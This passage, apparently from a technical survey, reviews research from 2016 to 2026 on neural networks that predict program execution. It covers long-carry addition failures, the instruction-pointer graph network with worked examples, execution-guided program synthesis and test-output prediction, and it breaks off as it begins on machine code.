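Adding 31 and 1 in binary requires a carry that passes through several columns:

| Column, from the right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry from the previous column | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in column 6 of the answer depends on column 1. An adder that checks for a carry at most four columns to the right would get the first five columns right but put a 0 in the sixth, giving 0 instead of 32.

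Random tests rarely expose this mistake. A binary column passes on a carry half the time, so the chance of a carry travelling $k$ columns is about $2^{-k}$. For 20 columns, that is less than one in a million. Even among sums of 2,000-bit numbers, at most about one in 500 contains such a carry.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, therefore tested sums built to contain long carries. Their networks got over 99% of random sums entirely right, even when the sums were much longer than those in training, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 binary columns. In decimal addition, where long carries are rarer still, most failed on carries longer than about six digits. Even after training on 20-digit numbers with long carries, the networks usually managed carries of length 20 but not 30.

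The Neural GPU's design allows a carry to cross the whole number, because information can move at least one cell per layer in every update and there are as many updates as input symbols. Price and colleagues trained the same decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each network failed half the time. This length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. A rough extrapolation suggests that finding a network that could handle 1,000-digit carries would take 200 million attempts.

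The networks also made odd errors in multiplication. One network could multiply 2 by 2 and almost always got random 100-digit products right, but it gave a wrong answer for 2 times 2 when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Different networks failed on different examples, so averaging several of them would remove these errors. Averaging would not fix the errors on long carries, because all the networks failed on those. It had not fixed the errors of the LSTMs in Zaremba's dissertation either.

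*Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) made training far more reliable. All the trained networks had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. A network could still fail on every long carry and have an error rate that low on random numbers.

### Scores on the 2014 programs

In 2018, two groups returned to Zaremba and Sutskever's program tasks. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly, with the same weights each time, instead of a fixed stack of different layers. The number of repetitions can depend on the input. In one version, the network predicts at each step which positions in the text need further processing and copies the others forward unchanged. Given enough memory and a number of steps that grows with the input, a Universal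 Transformer is Turing complete.

They trained without a curriculum on a random mixture of difficulties, up to length 5 and nesting 2, and tested without teacher forcing. In the table, "control" means programs built around if-statements.

| Network | Programs, per character | Programs, exact match | Control, exact match | Addition, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53% | 12% | 21% | 11% |
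| Transformer | 71% | 29% | 66% | 100% |
| Universal Transformer | 89% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The Universal Transformer also scored 100% on the memorization tasks. Its 63% on full programs was a large improvement, but more than a third of its answers were still wrong, even though the programs were no harder than those it had trained on.

Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, used a recurrent network with its memory divided into several slots. At every step, each slot uses attention to take in information from the other slots and the new input, which should make it easier to combine, say, the values of two variables. On full programs of length 5 and nesting 2, this network predicted 79.0% of characters correctly, compared with 66.1% for an LSTM. The researchers did not report how often the whole answer was correct. If errors were independent, a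 network with 79% accuracy per character would get only about a quarter of six-character answers entirely right.

External memory of the kind in the Neural Turing Machine helped much less. Its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, scored 69.5% on full programs in the same comparison. On the control task it scored 83.8%, below the LSTM's 97.4%. It copied, reversed and doubled sequences perfectly, so storing and retrieving a program's text was not enough to evaluate the program.

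The 79% and the 89% come from different set-ups, so they do not show which network is better. The two groups' LSTMs scored 66.1% and 53% per character on programs of nominally the same difficulty, and 99.8% and 83% on addition. Santoro and colleagues also changed the programs to print only the last digits of a long result.

Neither group tested programs longer or more deeply nested than those in training, but Dehghani and colleagues tried longer inputs on simpler tasks. After training on sequences of 40 symbols, the Universal Transformer copied 35% of sequences of 400 symbols without error. It got 2% of additions right, while the LSTM and the ordinary transformer got none right. Repeating a layer thus let the model spend more steps on a longer input, but training rarely produced a procedure that used them correctly.

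The idea has since come back. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), several lines of research converged in 2025 and 2026 on networks that apply one block repeatedly, learn when to stop, and keep some form of memory between repetitions. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a network that reads a learned program one symbol at a time and updates a program state after each, so longer programs get more steps.

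## 2020: a network structured like an interpreter

The networks of 2018 read a program as a plain sequence of characters, so they had to learn where a loop begins and which lines an if-statement skips. In 2020, Bieber and colleagues supplied this information directly by building the Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Network, which moves an instruction pointer along the program's control flow graph. The network still has to learn from examples what `+=` does and when a condition is true. The researchers trained it on programs of at most 10 lines and tested it on programs of 20 to 100 lines. Neither 2018 group had run this kind of test on full programs.

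### From the true trace to a learned route

The design is easiest to understand through three simpler recurrent networks. All three keep a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that stands in for the values of the variables, and update it one statement at a time:

$$h_t = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1},\ \text{Embed}(x_{n_{t-1}}))$$

Here $x_n$ is statement number $n$, $n_{t-1}$ is the current position of the instruction pointer, and RNN is a two-layer LSTM. Embed turns the statement into a vector. This is simple in Bieber and colleagues' toy version of Python, because four values describe any statement: its indentation, operation, variable and number. The statement `v0 += 4`, indented twice, becomes (2, +=, v0, 4).

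The three networks differ in how the pointer moves. The line-by-line network sets $n_t = t$, so it reads every statement once from top to bottom, including those in branches an interpreter would skip. The trace network gets the order in which the statements execute, which Bieber and colleagues obtained by running the program. It is useful only for comparison, since a network that must predict a program's output has no trace to follow.

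The third network chooses its own route. At a branch, a small extra layer scores the two possible next statements, and the pointer moves to the one with the higher score. The branch decision is now latent, meaning that the training data give only the final result and the network has to learn the correct branches itself. Training works by small adjustments, but the choice between two scores is all or nothing. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.4 does not change the route, so the result does not show whether the change was in the right direction.

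Graves and colleagues had solved the same problem in the Neural Turing Machine by reading a weighted average of all memory rows. *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to an instruction pointer. Its system runs Forth programs with gaps for a neural network to fill. The pointer is a set of weights over the commands, and the next state is the weighted sum of the states each command would produce. Given a partly written bubble sort and trained on lists of two or three digits, the system sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy. The meaning of the ordinary Forth commands was built in, whereas Bieber and colleagues' network has to learn what every statement means.

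### The equations

The network replaces the single pointer position with a soft instruction pointer $p_{t,n}$, the probability that execution is at statement $n$ after $t$ steps. It also keeps a separate hidden state $h_{t,n}$ for each statement, which represents the variables if execution is at $n$. At the start, the first statement has probability 1 and all hidden states are zero.

Each step begins by executing every statement on its own hidden state, which gives a state proposal:

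$$a_{t,n} = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1,n},\ \text{Embed}(x_n))$$

If two statements $n_1$ and $n_2$ can follow $n$, the network computes a soft branch decision from the proposal:

$$b_{t,n,n_1},\ b_{t,n,n_2} = \text{softmax}(\text{Dense}(a_{t,n}))$$

Dense is the small layer that computes the two scores, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If only one statement can follow, its $b$ is 1. The pointer's probability then flows along the arrows of the control flow graph. The new probability of statement $n$ is a sum over $N_{\text{in}}(n)$, the statements that can come immediately before it:

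$$p_{t,n} = \sum_{n' \in N_{\text{in}}(n)} p_{t-1,n'}\, b_{t,n',n}$$

The state proposals flow along the same arrows, with the same weights:

$$h_{t,n} = \sum_{n' \in N_{\text{in}}(n)} p_{t-1,n'}\, b_{t,n',n}\, a_{t,n'}$$

The paper prints the last factor as $a_{t,n}$, which appears to be a slip, because it would give statement $n$ the result of executing $n$ before execution has reached it. According to the paper, a statement passes its proposal to its successors, so the index has to be $n'$.

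### One branch worked by hand

The following program has three statements and an exit:

```
0  v0 = 12
1  if v0 % 10 < 3:
2      v0 += 4
3  <exit>
```

The expression `v0 % 10` gives the last digit of `v0`, which is 2. Since 2 is less than 3, the condition is true and the result is 16. Suppose that a hidden state has only two entries, the first for "`v0` is 12" and the second for "`v0` is 16". (Bieber and colleagues used 200 or 300 entries without assigned meanings.) Suppose also that the network has learned what the statements do and gives the correct branch a probability of 0.9.

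| Step | Pointer afterwards | Hidden state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Statement 0: 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Statement 1: 1 | (1, 0) at statement 1 |
| 2 | Statement 2: 0.9, exit: 0.1 | (0.9, 0) at statement 2, (0.1, 0) at exit |
| 3 | Exit: 1 | (0.1, 0.9) at exit |

In step 2, the if-statement leaves `v0` at 12 and divides the state (1, 0) between its two successors. In step 3, statement 2 adds 4 and produces the proposed state (0, 1). The exit, whose only successor is itself, produces the proposed state (1, 0), because the value 12 reached it directly. The exit's new state is 0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 0.9). An output layer turns this into probabilities for the possible answers, of which 16 is the most likely.

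The example assumes that the LSTM still proposes (0, 1) at full strength for statement 2 when its input is the weakened state (0.9, 0). The LSTM has to learn to do this too.

The final state is a mixture of two runs, one of which took the wrong branch. This does little harm after one branch, but if a program has 20 branches in a row and the network gives each correct one a weight of 0.9, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the weight stays on the correct route. The network therefore needs decisions close to 0 or 1 on longer programs, and Bieber and colleagues found that it often makes them. If every decision is correct and exactly 0 or 1, the network becomes identical to the one that follows the true trace. Some setting of its parameters might therefore work like an interpreter on programs of any length, if the network could take as many steps as the program needs.

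### Too few steps for the full trace

Bieber and colleagues deliberately did not allow that many steps. For a program $x$, the network takes

$$T(x) = \sum_{i} 2^{\text{LoopNesting}(i)} + \sum_{i \in \text{Loops}(x)} 2^{\text{LoopNesting}(i)}$$

steps, where the first sum covers all statements including the exit, and LoopNesting($i$) is the number of loops that contain statement $i$. The second sum covers only the lines that begin a loop. One of the paper's example programs shows the effect:

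```
0  v0 = 23
1  v1 = 6
2  while v1 > 0:
3      v1 -= 1
4      if v0 % 10 <= 3:
5          v0 += 4
6          v0 *= 6
7      v0 -= 1
8  <exit>
```

The loop runs six times. The condition on line 4 is true in the first two passes and false in the other four, and an interpreter executes 31 statements to reach the result, 985. The network is limited to 15 steps, a total that counts lines 0, 1, 2 and 8 once and the five lines inside the loop twice, plus one more step for the loop. This is exactly enough to go through the whole loop body twice and exit, so the network has to compute 985 without executing every statement in turn.

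### Results on longer programs

The training set had five million random programs, and each network went through it three times. The test set had 500 programs at each length from 20 to 100, in steps of 10. The task was to predict the final value of `v0` modulo 1000. The network chose one of 1,000 possible answers, so it got no credit for getting only some of the digits right.

The comparison included a gated graph neural network, a standard design in which every node of a graph repeatedly receives messages from its neighbours and updates its state. On a control flow graph, the messages travel in both directions along the arrows. The network has no instruction pointer, and it reads each statement only once, to set that node's starting state. Bieber and colleagues also built two hybrids of this network and their own. "NoExecute" keeps the soft pointer and branch decisions from their network,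 but replaces the LSTM that executes a statement at every visit with part of the gated graph network. "NoControl" keeps that LSTM, but sends its results to all neighbouring statements without a pointer or branch decisions.

| Network | Full programs | One statement hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trace network (given the true route) | 66.4% | not applicable |
| Instruction-pointer network | 62.1% | 29.1% |
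| NoExecute | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| Line-by-line network | 32.0% | 11.5% |
| NoControl | 28.1% | 8.1% |
| Gated graph network | 16.0% | 5.7% |

Adding the pointer raises accuracy on full programs the most, by 34.7 points for the gated graph network and 34.0 points for NoControl. Executing each statement with an LSTM adds 12.1 points without the pointer and 11.4 with it. The two parts seem to contribute nearly independently, and tracking where execution goes next raises accuracy about three times as much as the better way of updating the state.

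Bieber and colleagues describe the gated graph network as exactly what remains when both parts are replaced. A NeurIPS reviewer, in comments published with the paper, doubted this because the two designs apply their nonlinear operations in a different order. That would affect how well the 16.0% fits into the comparison, but not the gap between the full network and NoControl. Another reviewer found it strange to stop training after three passes through the data, and longer training might have helped some of the weaker networks.

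On programs of the length used in training, the line-by-line network did almost as well as the instruction-pointer network. On longer programs, every network became less accurate, but the instruction-pointer network's accuracy fell more slowly. The longer programs also contain new structures. A program with three nested loops needs at least 11 lines in this language, so the networks could not have seen one in training.

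Surprisingly, the instruction-pointer network beat the trace network at some lengths, even though the trace network had the correct route through every program. This is probably because the true trace of a long program with loops can be very long, which gives an LSTM that makes a small error at each step many chances to go wrong. The instruction-pointer network takes fewer steps, though it still took well over 100 on some test programs after training mostly with 16 or fewer.

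### Programs with a hidden statement

In the second task, Bieber and colleagues hid one random statement that was not part of the control flow, and the network still had to predict the result of the complete program. They included the task because a network that can evaluate unfinished programs could guide a search for new programs.

Even a perfect interpreter could not always solve this task. If line 2 of the three-statement program above is hidden, the result depends on what that line does to the value 12. But if the program starts with `v0 = 17`, the condition is false and the answer is 17 whatever line 2 contains. A later `v0 *= 0` would also erase the effect of a hidden statement. In other cases the network has to guess. The language has three arithmetic operations and ten possible numbers, which makes 30 candidates for the hidden statement.

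The instruction-pointer network's 29.1% is therefore hard to judge on its own, because Bieber and colleagues do not give the highest achievable score. Comparing it with the line-by-line network's 11.5% is more useful. To recognize that execution never reaches a hidden line, a network must choose the correct branch, and the pointer was designed for this part of the task.

### Does a shortcut count as execution?

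The soft pointer shows which statements the network visits. Bieber and colleagues plotted it for two programs, each with two starting values of `v0`. In the first program, almost all the probability went to the statements that affected the result. In the second, the network went through the body of a while-loop once, whereas the true trace goes through it seven times.

A shortcut like this can be exact. For example, one multiplication can replace a loop of repeated additions. Loops that contain an if-statement are harder, but they also have an exact shortcut. In this language, every operation and condition depends only on `v0` modulo 1000 and the loop counters, so a table can list the state that one pass through the loop produces from each possible starting state. Combining the table with itself gives the effect of two passes, and repeating this gives four, then eight.

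Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, turned this idea into a theorem. They studied finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and a rule $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$ that gives the next state $q_t$ from the previous state and the next input symbol $\sigma_t$. They defined a shortcut as a family of networks that gives exactly the right states for inputs of every length $T$, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than $T$. They proved that every finite automaton has a transformer shortcut whose number of layers is proportional to $\log T$.

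The shortcuts that networks learn are less reliable. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, and the best of them reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of that length for all 19 automata tested. On longer sequences, accuracy dropped sharply. One task was to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The transformers seem to have counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd, so they failed on counts that were rare in training. An LSTM, which only has to store one bit and flip it at each 1, stayed at 100%.

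The same question arises for the loop that the instruction-pointer network visited once. The network may have learned a rule that holds for any number of passes, or it may have learned separately what happens for each number of passes it saw in training. The experiment cannot show which, because a loop's counter starts from a single digit in both the training and the test programs. Longer programs have more loops and deeper nesting, but no single loop is set to repeat 20 times. The network's accuracy on long programs is therefore evidence that it learned something general about how statements combine, but much weaker evidence that it learned a general rule for loops.

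The pointer also shows only where the network is, and the hidden state could contain something other than the current values of the variables. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) give an example from algorithm induction, a standard graph network trained to do insertion sort, with the correct intermediate steps included in its training data. They applied the network's output layer to its internal state after every step, on 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four steps, the output was already sorted for 32 of the lists, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on every list, so the network had learned to sort by some other method.

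Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that converts the state of each item into one of a few discrete values after every step. Trained only on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128. Without extra training signals about whether the inner loop was still running, the network failed even on lists of 16, despite its discrete states. Bieber and colleagues' network had neither discrete states nor training signals for intermediate steps, so its method was less constrained.

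For output prediction, a shortcut that always gives the right result is as good as following the trace. But a network that goes through the loop once may never represent the value of `v0` after the fourth pass, so the shortcut is not enough for someone who wants to know that value. The instruction-pointer network was also wrong on 38% of the longer programs, so its shortcuts and branch decisions together fell well short of a general procedure.

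### The limits of the toy language

The programs contain assignments, if-statements, while-loops, and commands to leave a loop or skip to its next pass. They have no functions, lists, text or input. The arithmetic uses only `v0`, and the other variables, `v1` to `v9`, are loop counters. `v0` starts between 0 and 999, and the program can only add, subtract or multiply by a single digit. Every if-statement compares the last digit of `v0` with another digit.

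Although the language has ten variable names, this means the network only has to keep track of one number with 1,000 possible values, apart from the loop counters. It never has to handle the long carries on which the Neural GPU failed. Bieber and colleagues limited the range of values to test longer programs separately from larger numbers, and left the combination for later. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked whether renaming the variables would change the network's answers. The experiments do not test this, and since the result is always in `v0`, training did not require the network to learn that names are arbitrary.

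The four-value description of a statement also works only because the language is so restricted. *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (Bieber, Goel and colleagues, 2022) extended the network to predict which errors programs from coding competitions will cause when they run. According to *A Library for Representing Python Programs as Graphs for Machine Learning* (2022), this follow-up work had to represent each statement as a sequence of tokens instead of four values. The programs needed up to 174 steps, even with the same limit on loops, and the researchers excluded any program that called a function it defined itself. They suggested that a future network should cover several execution steps in a single network step, which would make shortcuts part of the design.

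## Program synthesis: predicting what candidate programs will do, 2018 to 2026

A program synthesizer that works from examples usually writes its program piece by piece, and the number of possible programs grows very quickly with length. The toy language of Bieber and colleagues has 30 possible arithmetic statements for each line, so there are 24.3 million possible sequences of five. The search is much easier if the synthesizer has information about what its unfinished program has computed so far, and Bieber and colleagues had this use in mind for their hidden-statement task.

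### A small example

Suppose the synthesizer has to find a program that fits two examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [1, −2, 0] | [4, −2, 2] |
| [−3, 1, 0] | [−4, 4, 2] |

One solution adds 1 to every number and then doubles the results. If the synthesizer has already written the code that adds 1, the lists at that point are [2, −1, 1] and [−2, 2, 1]. Every number in the outputs is twice the corresponding number here, so it is easy to see that the missing step is doubling. A network that gets only the original examples and the program's text has to learn to execute the program to work out the intermediate lists itself.

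An interpreter can provide the lists, but only if the code so far can run. A C program that ends at `a[i] = a[i] +` does not compile. In a functional language, where functions can take other functions as arguments, the solution could be `map(x → 2*x, map(x → x+1, input))`. A synthesizer that writes the outer `map` first cannot run it yet, because it has not written the list that `map` applies to.

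### Running every finished statement

In *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, Chen, Liu and Song (2019) had the network write one statement at a time and ran each statement in a real interpreter, so the network never had to predict what its own statements did. For each example, the network receives the current state and the desired output. In the list task, it starts with [1, −2, 0] and [4, −2, 2] and writes a statement that adds 1 to each number. After the interpreter runs the statement, the network receives [2, −1, 1] and [4, −2, 2], as if this were a new and easier task.

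If-statements take more work because different examples can follow different branches. The network first writes the condition, and the interpreter evaluates it on every example. The network then writes each branch using only the examples that reach it. Similarly, it writes the body of a while-loop using only the examples for which the loop's condition is true. To get training data, Chen, Liu and Song ran known programs and recorded the state before each statement.

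They tested the method on Karel, an educational language for moving a robot around a grid and picking up or placing markers. The synthesizer got five pairs of input and output grids, and its program counted as correct if it also worked on a sixth. The baseline was a network that writes the whole program without running any of it. With supervised training, running the statements raised accuracy from 71.9% to 85.1%. When both methods also used reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 86.0%. Training 15 networks and choosing among their programs raised accuracy to 92.0%.

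Under supervised training, the share of programs identical to the one that generated the examples rose only from 39.9% to 40.9%, so most of the gain came from programs that were written differently but passed the same tests. Six pairs of grids can easily fail to reveal a difference between two programs, so some of these programs were probably wrong on other grids.

### A learned executor for unfinished C code

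Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, replaced the interpreter with a second network, the latent executor. It produces an estimate $\hat I_t$ of the current lists after every token, even in the middle of a statement:

$$(h_t, p_t) = \text{ProgramDecoder}(h_{t-1}, p_{t-1};\ \hat I_{t-1}, O)$$

$$\hat I_t = \text{LatentExecutor}(\hat I_{t-1}, h_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the token that the synthesizer writes at step $t$, $h_t$ is a vector representing the program so far, and $O$ is the desired output. The first estimate, $\hat I_0$, is the real input. For each position in a list, the executor assigns a probability to every integer from −4 to 4. Once the synthesizer has written C code that adds 1 to the first number, the estimate for that position in the first example should ideally move from 1 to 2. The synthesizer then uses the estimate in place of the interpreter's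 result that Chen, Liu and Song's network would use.

There are no correct intermediate values to train on, because an unfinished C program has no well-defined result. Training therefore compares only the last estimate with the desired output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Exec}} = \text{Loss}(\hat I_T, O)$$

This does not force the earlier estimates to match what the finished statements do. Since $h_t$ also depends on $O$, the executor could get even the last estimate right partly by copying the desired output. The experiments test whether the estimates help the synthesizer, and inaccurate estimates could still help.

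Chen, Song and Tian found that a synthesizer finds a correct program more often when a trained executor gives it running estimates of the program's results. They trained on 500,000 random programs in a small part of C, with loops, if-statements, and addition and subtraction of small numbers. Given five examples, the full system found a program that was also right on five further examples in 55.2% of cases, compared with 38.6% without the executor and 37.6% for RobustFill, an earlier synthesizer. Another version trained the executor to predict the final output but gave the synthesizer no running estimates. It reached 42.9%, so most of the gain came from updating the estimates while writing. The executor helped most with programs that treat different parts of a list differently.

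On Karel, where a direct comparison with a real interpreter is possible, the learned executor scored 83.7%. Chen, Song and Tian compare this with 77.1% for the baseline and 86.0% for real execution, but both of those networks were trained with reinforcement learning, while theirs had only supervised training. It is fairer to compare it with their supervised scores, which were 71.9% for the baseline and 85.1% for real execution. By that measure, the learned executor recovered almost 90% of the gain from real execution, although other differences between the networks may account for some of it. The learned executor also has the advantages of working on code that no interpreter accepts and needing no recorded states for training.

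### Running what can be run

Often only part of an unfinished program is impossible to run. Nye, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics*, run the finished parts with an interpreter and use neural networks for the rest. Their synthesizer marks each unwritten part with `HOLE` and fills the holes one by one. For the list task, the search could go like this:

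```
1  HOLE
2  map(HOLE, HOLE)
3  map(HOLE, map(HOLE, input))
4  map(HOLE, map(x → x+1, input))
5  map(x → 2*x, map(x → x+1, input))
```

In line 4, the inner `map` is complete, so the interpreter runs it and gets [2, −1, 1] for the first example. The outer `map` still has a hole. A small network trained to stand in for `map` combines a vector for the hole with a vector for [2, −1, 1], and produces a vector that represents the unfinished program. In general, the value of a function $f$ with arguments $E_1, E_2, \dots$ is

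$$[\![f(E_1, E_2, \dots)]\!] = \begin{cases} f([\![E_1]\!], [\![E_2]\!], \dots) & \text{if all arguments have known values} \\ f^{nn}(\text{Embed}([\![E_1]\!]), \text{Embed}([\![E_2]\!]), \dots) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f^{nn}$ is the network for $f$, and Embed turns known values into vectors and leaves vectors as they are. From the resulting vector and the desired output, another network chooses how to fill the next hole.

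The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a way of reasoning about all the results a program could have. For example, `HOLE * 2` is even whatever whole number fills the hole, so a synthesizer searching for a program that outputs 7 can discard it. Rules like this never discard a program that could still succeed, but they keep many that cannot. Nye, Pu and colleagues compared a hand-written set of rules with a learned score on programs that build towers of blocks. The learned score rejected more of the bad candidates and kept about as many of the good ones, but unlike the rules, it can reject a program that could have succeeded.

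On list problems that needed two or three functions such as `map` and `filter`, the blended method was 5–10% more accurate than a recurrent network that read the unfinished program as text and had the same search budget. A version that used neural networks even for the finished parts also beat the recurrent network.

On a third set of problems, which involved editing text, an earlier system with a hand-built executor did better than the blended method. The earlier system's designers had to change the language so that unfinished programs could run. For instance, they split a function that cuts out part of a text into two, one for the start position and one for the end, so that each could run separately. Someone has to do this for every function with several arguments, which the blended method avoids. However, the blended method has a weakness with loops, because the network for an unfinished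 loop computes its vector in one fixed calculation, however many times the loop would repeat, and so has to learn a shortcut.

### Choosing among complete programs

Large language models changed the problem because they can write many complete programs for the same description. Running them all in an interpreter does not show which results are right. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sampled 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. At least one of the 100 was correct for 92.1% of the HumanEval problems, but a program picked at random was correct only 47.0% of the time.

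CodeT chooses among candidate programs by asking the model that wrote them to write tests as well, each consisting of an input and a predicted output. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, where the task is to square a number, two programs pass the same three tests and score 6, while a third program passes four tests and scores 4, so CodeT picks one of the first two. This method raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%.

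CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree. If a model keeps misreading a description in the same way, its wrong programs will pass its wrong tests. The tests also need inputs on which right and wrong programs behave differently. According to *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), few valid inputs in competitive programming expose such differences. The paper's system searches for these inputs and runs the candidates on them, which worked better than using random inputs or ordinary model-written tests.

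### DuET: running code and simulating pseudocode

Predicting a test's output is harder in one respect than the output prediction described so far, because the model gets a problem description and an input but no program, so it has to work out what a correct program would do. *DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of doing this. Both begin with the model writing pseudocode, a step-by-step plan in ordinary language. In the first, the model translates the plan into code and an interpreter runs it. In the second, the model works through the plan itself, writing out what happens at each step.

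Each route gives ten answers, and the answer with the most votes wins. If all ten answers from a route agree, they count double. For example, if six of the ten programs return 3 and four return 5, while all ten simulations give 5, then 3 gets 6 votes and 5 gets 4 + 20 = 24. If the simulations disagree, the method falls back on a prediction made directly from the description.

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 442 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems:

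| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction, leaderboard score | 67.5% |
| Direct prediction, vote among ten | 74.2% |
| Simulated pseudocode, vote among ten | 74.1% |
| Generated code run by an interpreter, vote among ten | 75.5% |
| DuET | 81.1% |

Han and colleagues report a 13.6-point gain over the leaderboard score, but about half of it comes from voting alone. DuET scores 5.6 points higher than running ten generated programs. Having twenty answers instead of ten gives it an advantage, but the extra votes are unlikely to explain the whole lead. A version in which the model simulated the generated code instead of pseudocode, and which combined those answers with the results of running the code, reached only 77.4% accuracy.

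Simulating pseudocode did no better than predicting the output directly, but it still helps when combined with running generated code because the two methods make different errors. In one problem, the plan correctly required putting sorted values back into a list from left to right. The generated code instead put them back in the order it had found the positions, so running it produced a wrong answer, while simulating the plan produced the right one.

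In another problem, the task was to find the fewest digits to delete from 2245047 to leave a number divisible by 25. The answer is two, which leaves 22450. The model's plan and code were both correct, but its simulation of the code wrongly treated the number as ending in two zeros and gave an answer of zero deletions. Each simulated step is another chance to misread a digit, an error an interpreter does not make. Simulation became less reliable than running the code when the code needed more than about 100 steps.

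Han and colleagues also divided a smaller set of 76 problems according to whether the generated code was correct:

| Generated code | Running the code | Simulating pseudocode | DuET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86.7% | 97.3% |
| Wrong | 39.4% | 53.9% | 51.1% |

Some other method beats DuET in each row, but DuET does best overall because nobody knows beforehand whether the code is correct. These figures are for a 2024 model because the benchmark's test-output task did not support newer ones. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors of both kinds.

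Better predictions of test outputs can also help choose programs. With Llama-3.1-8B on easy LiveCodeBench problems, picking a program at random gave 33.9% correct, CodeT 54.2% and DuET 57.4%. Taking the expected outputs only from generated code gave 48.6%. Han and colleagues suggest that such tests are circular, because if most generated programs share a mistake, the expected outputs contain it too and the filter favours programs with that mistake. On a harder benchmark with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, DuET improved only from 24.0% to 25.3%.

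### Simulating the candidates themselves

Competition problems usually come with a few public tests, so the correct outputs for those inputs are known. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, had a language model write several programs and then predict what each would print on the public tests. The system submits the program with the most predicted passes. With programs $s$ from a set $S$ and tests $T$, this choice is

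$$\text{Best}(S) = \underset{s \in S}{\arg\max} \sum_{(in,\,out) \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[M(s, in) = out\right]$$

where $M(s, in)$ is the model's prediction and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

This raised the share of solved problems by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single program. Public tests help even though the problem description already includes them, because models often submit programs that fail them. On one benchmark, Qwen3-32B's programs passed all the public tests only 56.3% of the time.

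Maimon and colleagues trained their models specifically to predict execution. Their version of Meta's CWM correctly predicted the outputs of programs it had written 80.2% of the time on one benchmark and 86.5% on another. Choosing among candidate programs by running them on the public tests worked somewhat better than using the model's predictions, and the gap was larger for a smaller model. The models were still particularly weak at calculations such as multiplying large numbers.

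Simulation could save the most time on slow programs, such as the machine learning tasks Maimon and colleagues mention, which can take up to nine hours to run. Their experiments, however, used single-file competition programs, which an interpreter can run with little compute and without errors.

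## Machine code, processors and operating systems, 2018 to 2026

Much software comes without its source code. For the software inside routers and cameras, for example, security analysts usually have only the machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. Several groups have trained networks to predict how machine code executes, mostly as preparation for another task. Other networks predict which instruction a processor will execute next, how many clock cycles it will need, or what a computer will show on its screen.

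### What a compiler leaves behind

A compiler translates source code into machine code. Shi, Swersky and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Execution through Neural Code Fusion*, show what happens to the C loop `while (i<10) i++;`. In slightly simplified notation, it becomes:

```
1  cmp  [rbp-4], 9
2  jg   5
3  add  [rbp-4], 1
4  jmp  1
5  ...
```

`rbp` is a register, one of a small, fixed set of storage places inside the processor. Square brackets mean the contents of memory at an address, so `[rbp-4]` is the number stored 4 bytes below the address in `rbp`. Line 1 compares that number with 9, and line 2 leaves the loop if the number is greater than 9. Otherwise line 3 adds 1, and line 4 jumps back to the start. The name `i` and its declaration as an integer are gone. The instructions also have effects that their text doesn't show, a difficulty that *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) points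 out. For instance, `push` stores a value on the stack but also changes the register that marks the top of the stack.

The same source function can compile to very different machine code, depending on the processor and on how much the compiler optimizes it. In an example from *Trex* (Pei, Xuan and colleagues, 2020), one version of a function reads its first argument from `[ebp+8]` and another reads it from `[esp+4]`, but both refer to the same memory location. The first version begins with a `push`, which lowers `esp` by 4, and then copies `esp` into `ebp`, so `ebp+8` equals the original `esp+4`. A network that has not learned what `push` and `mov` do cannot tell from the text of the two expressions that they are equivalent.

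### Trex: learning from forced executions

Pei and colleagues wanted to recognize when two pieces of machine code come from the same source function. An analyst could then search other software for copies of a function with a known vulnerability.

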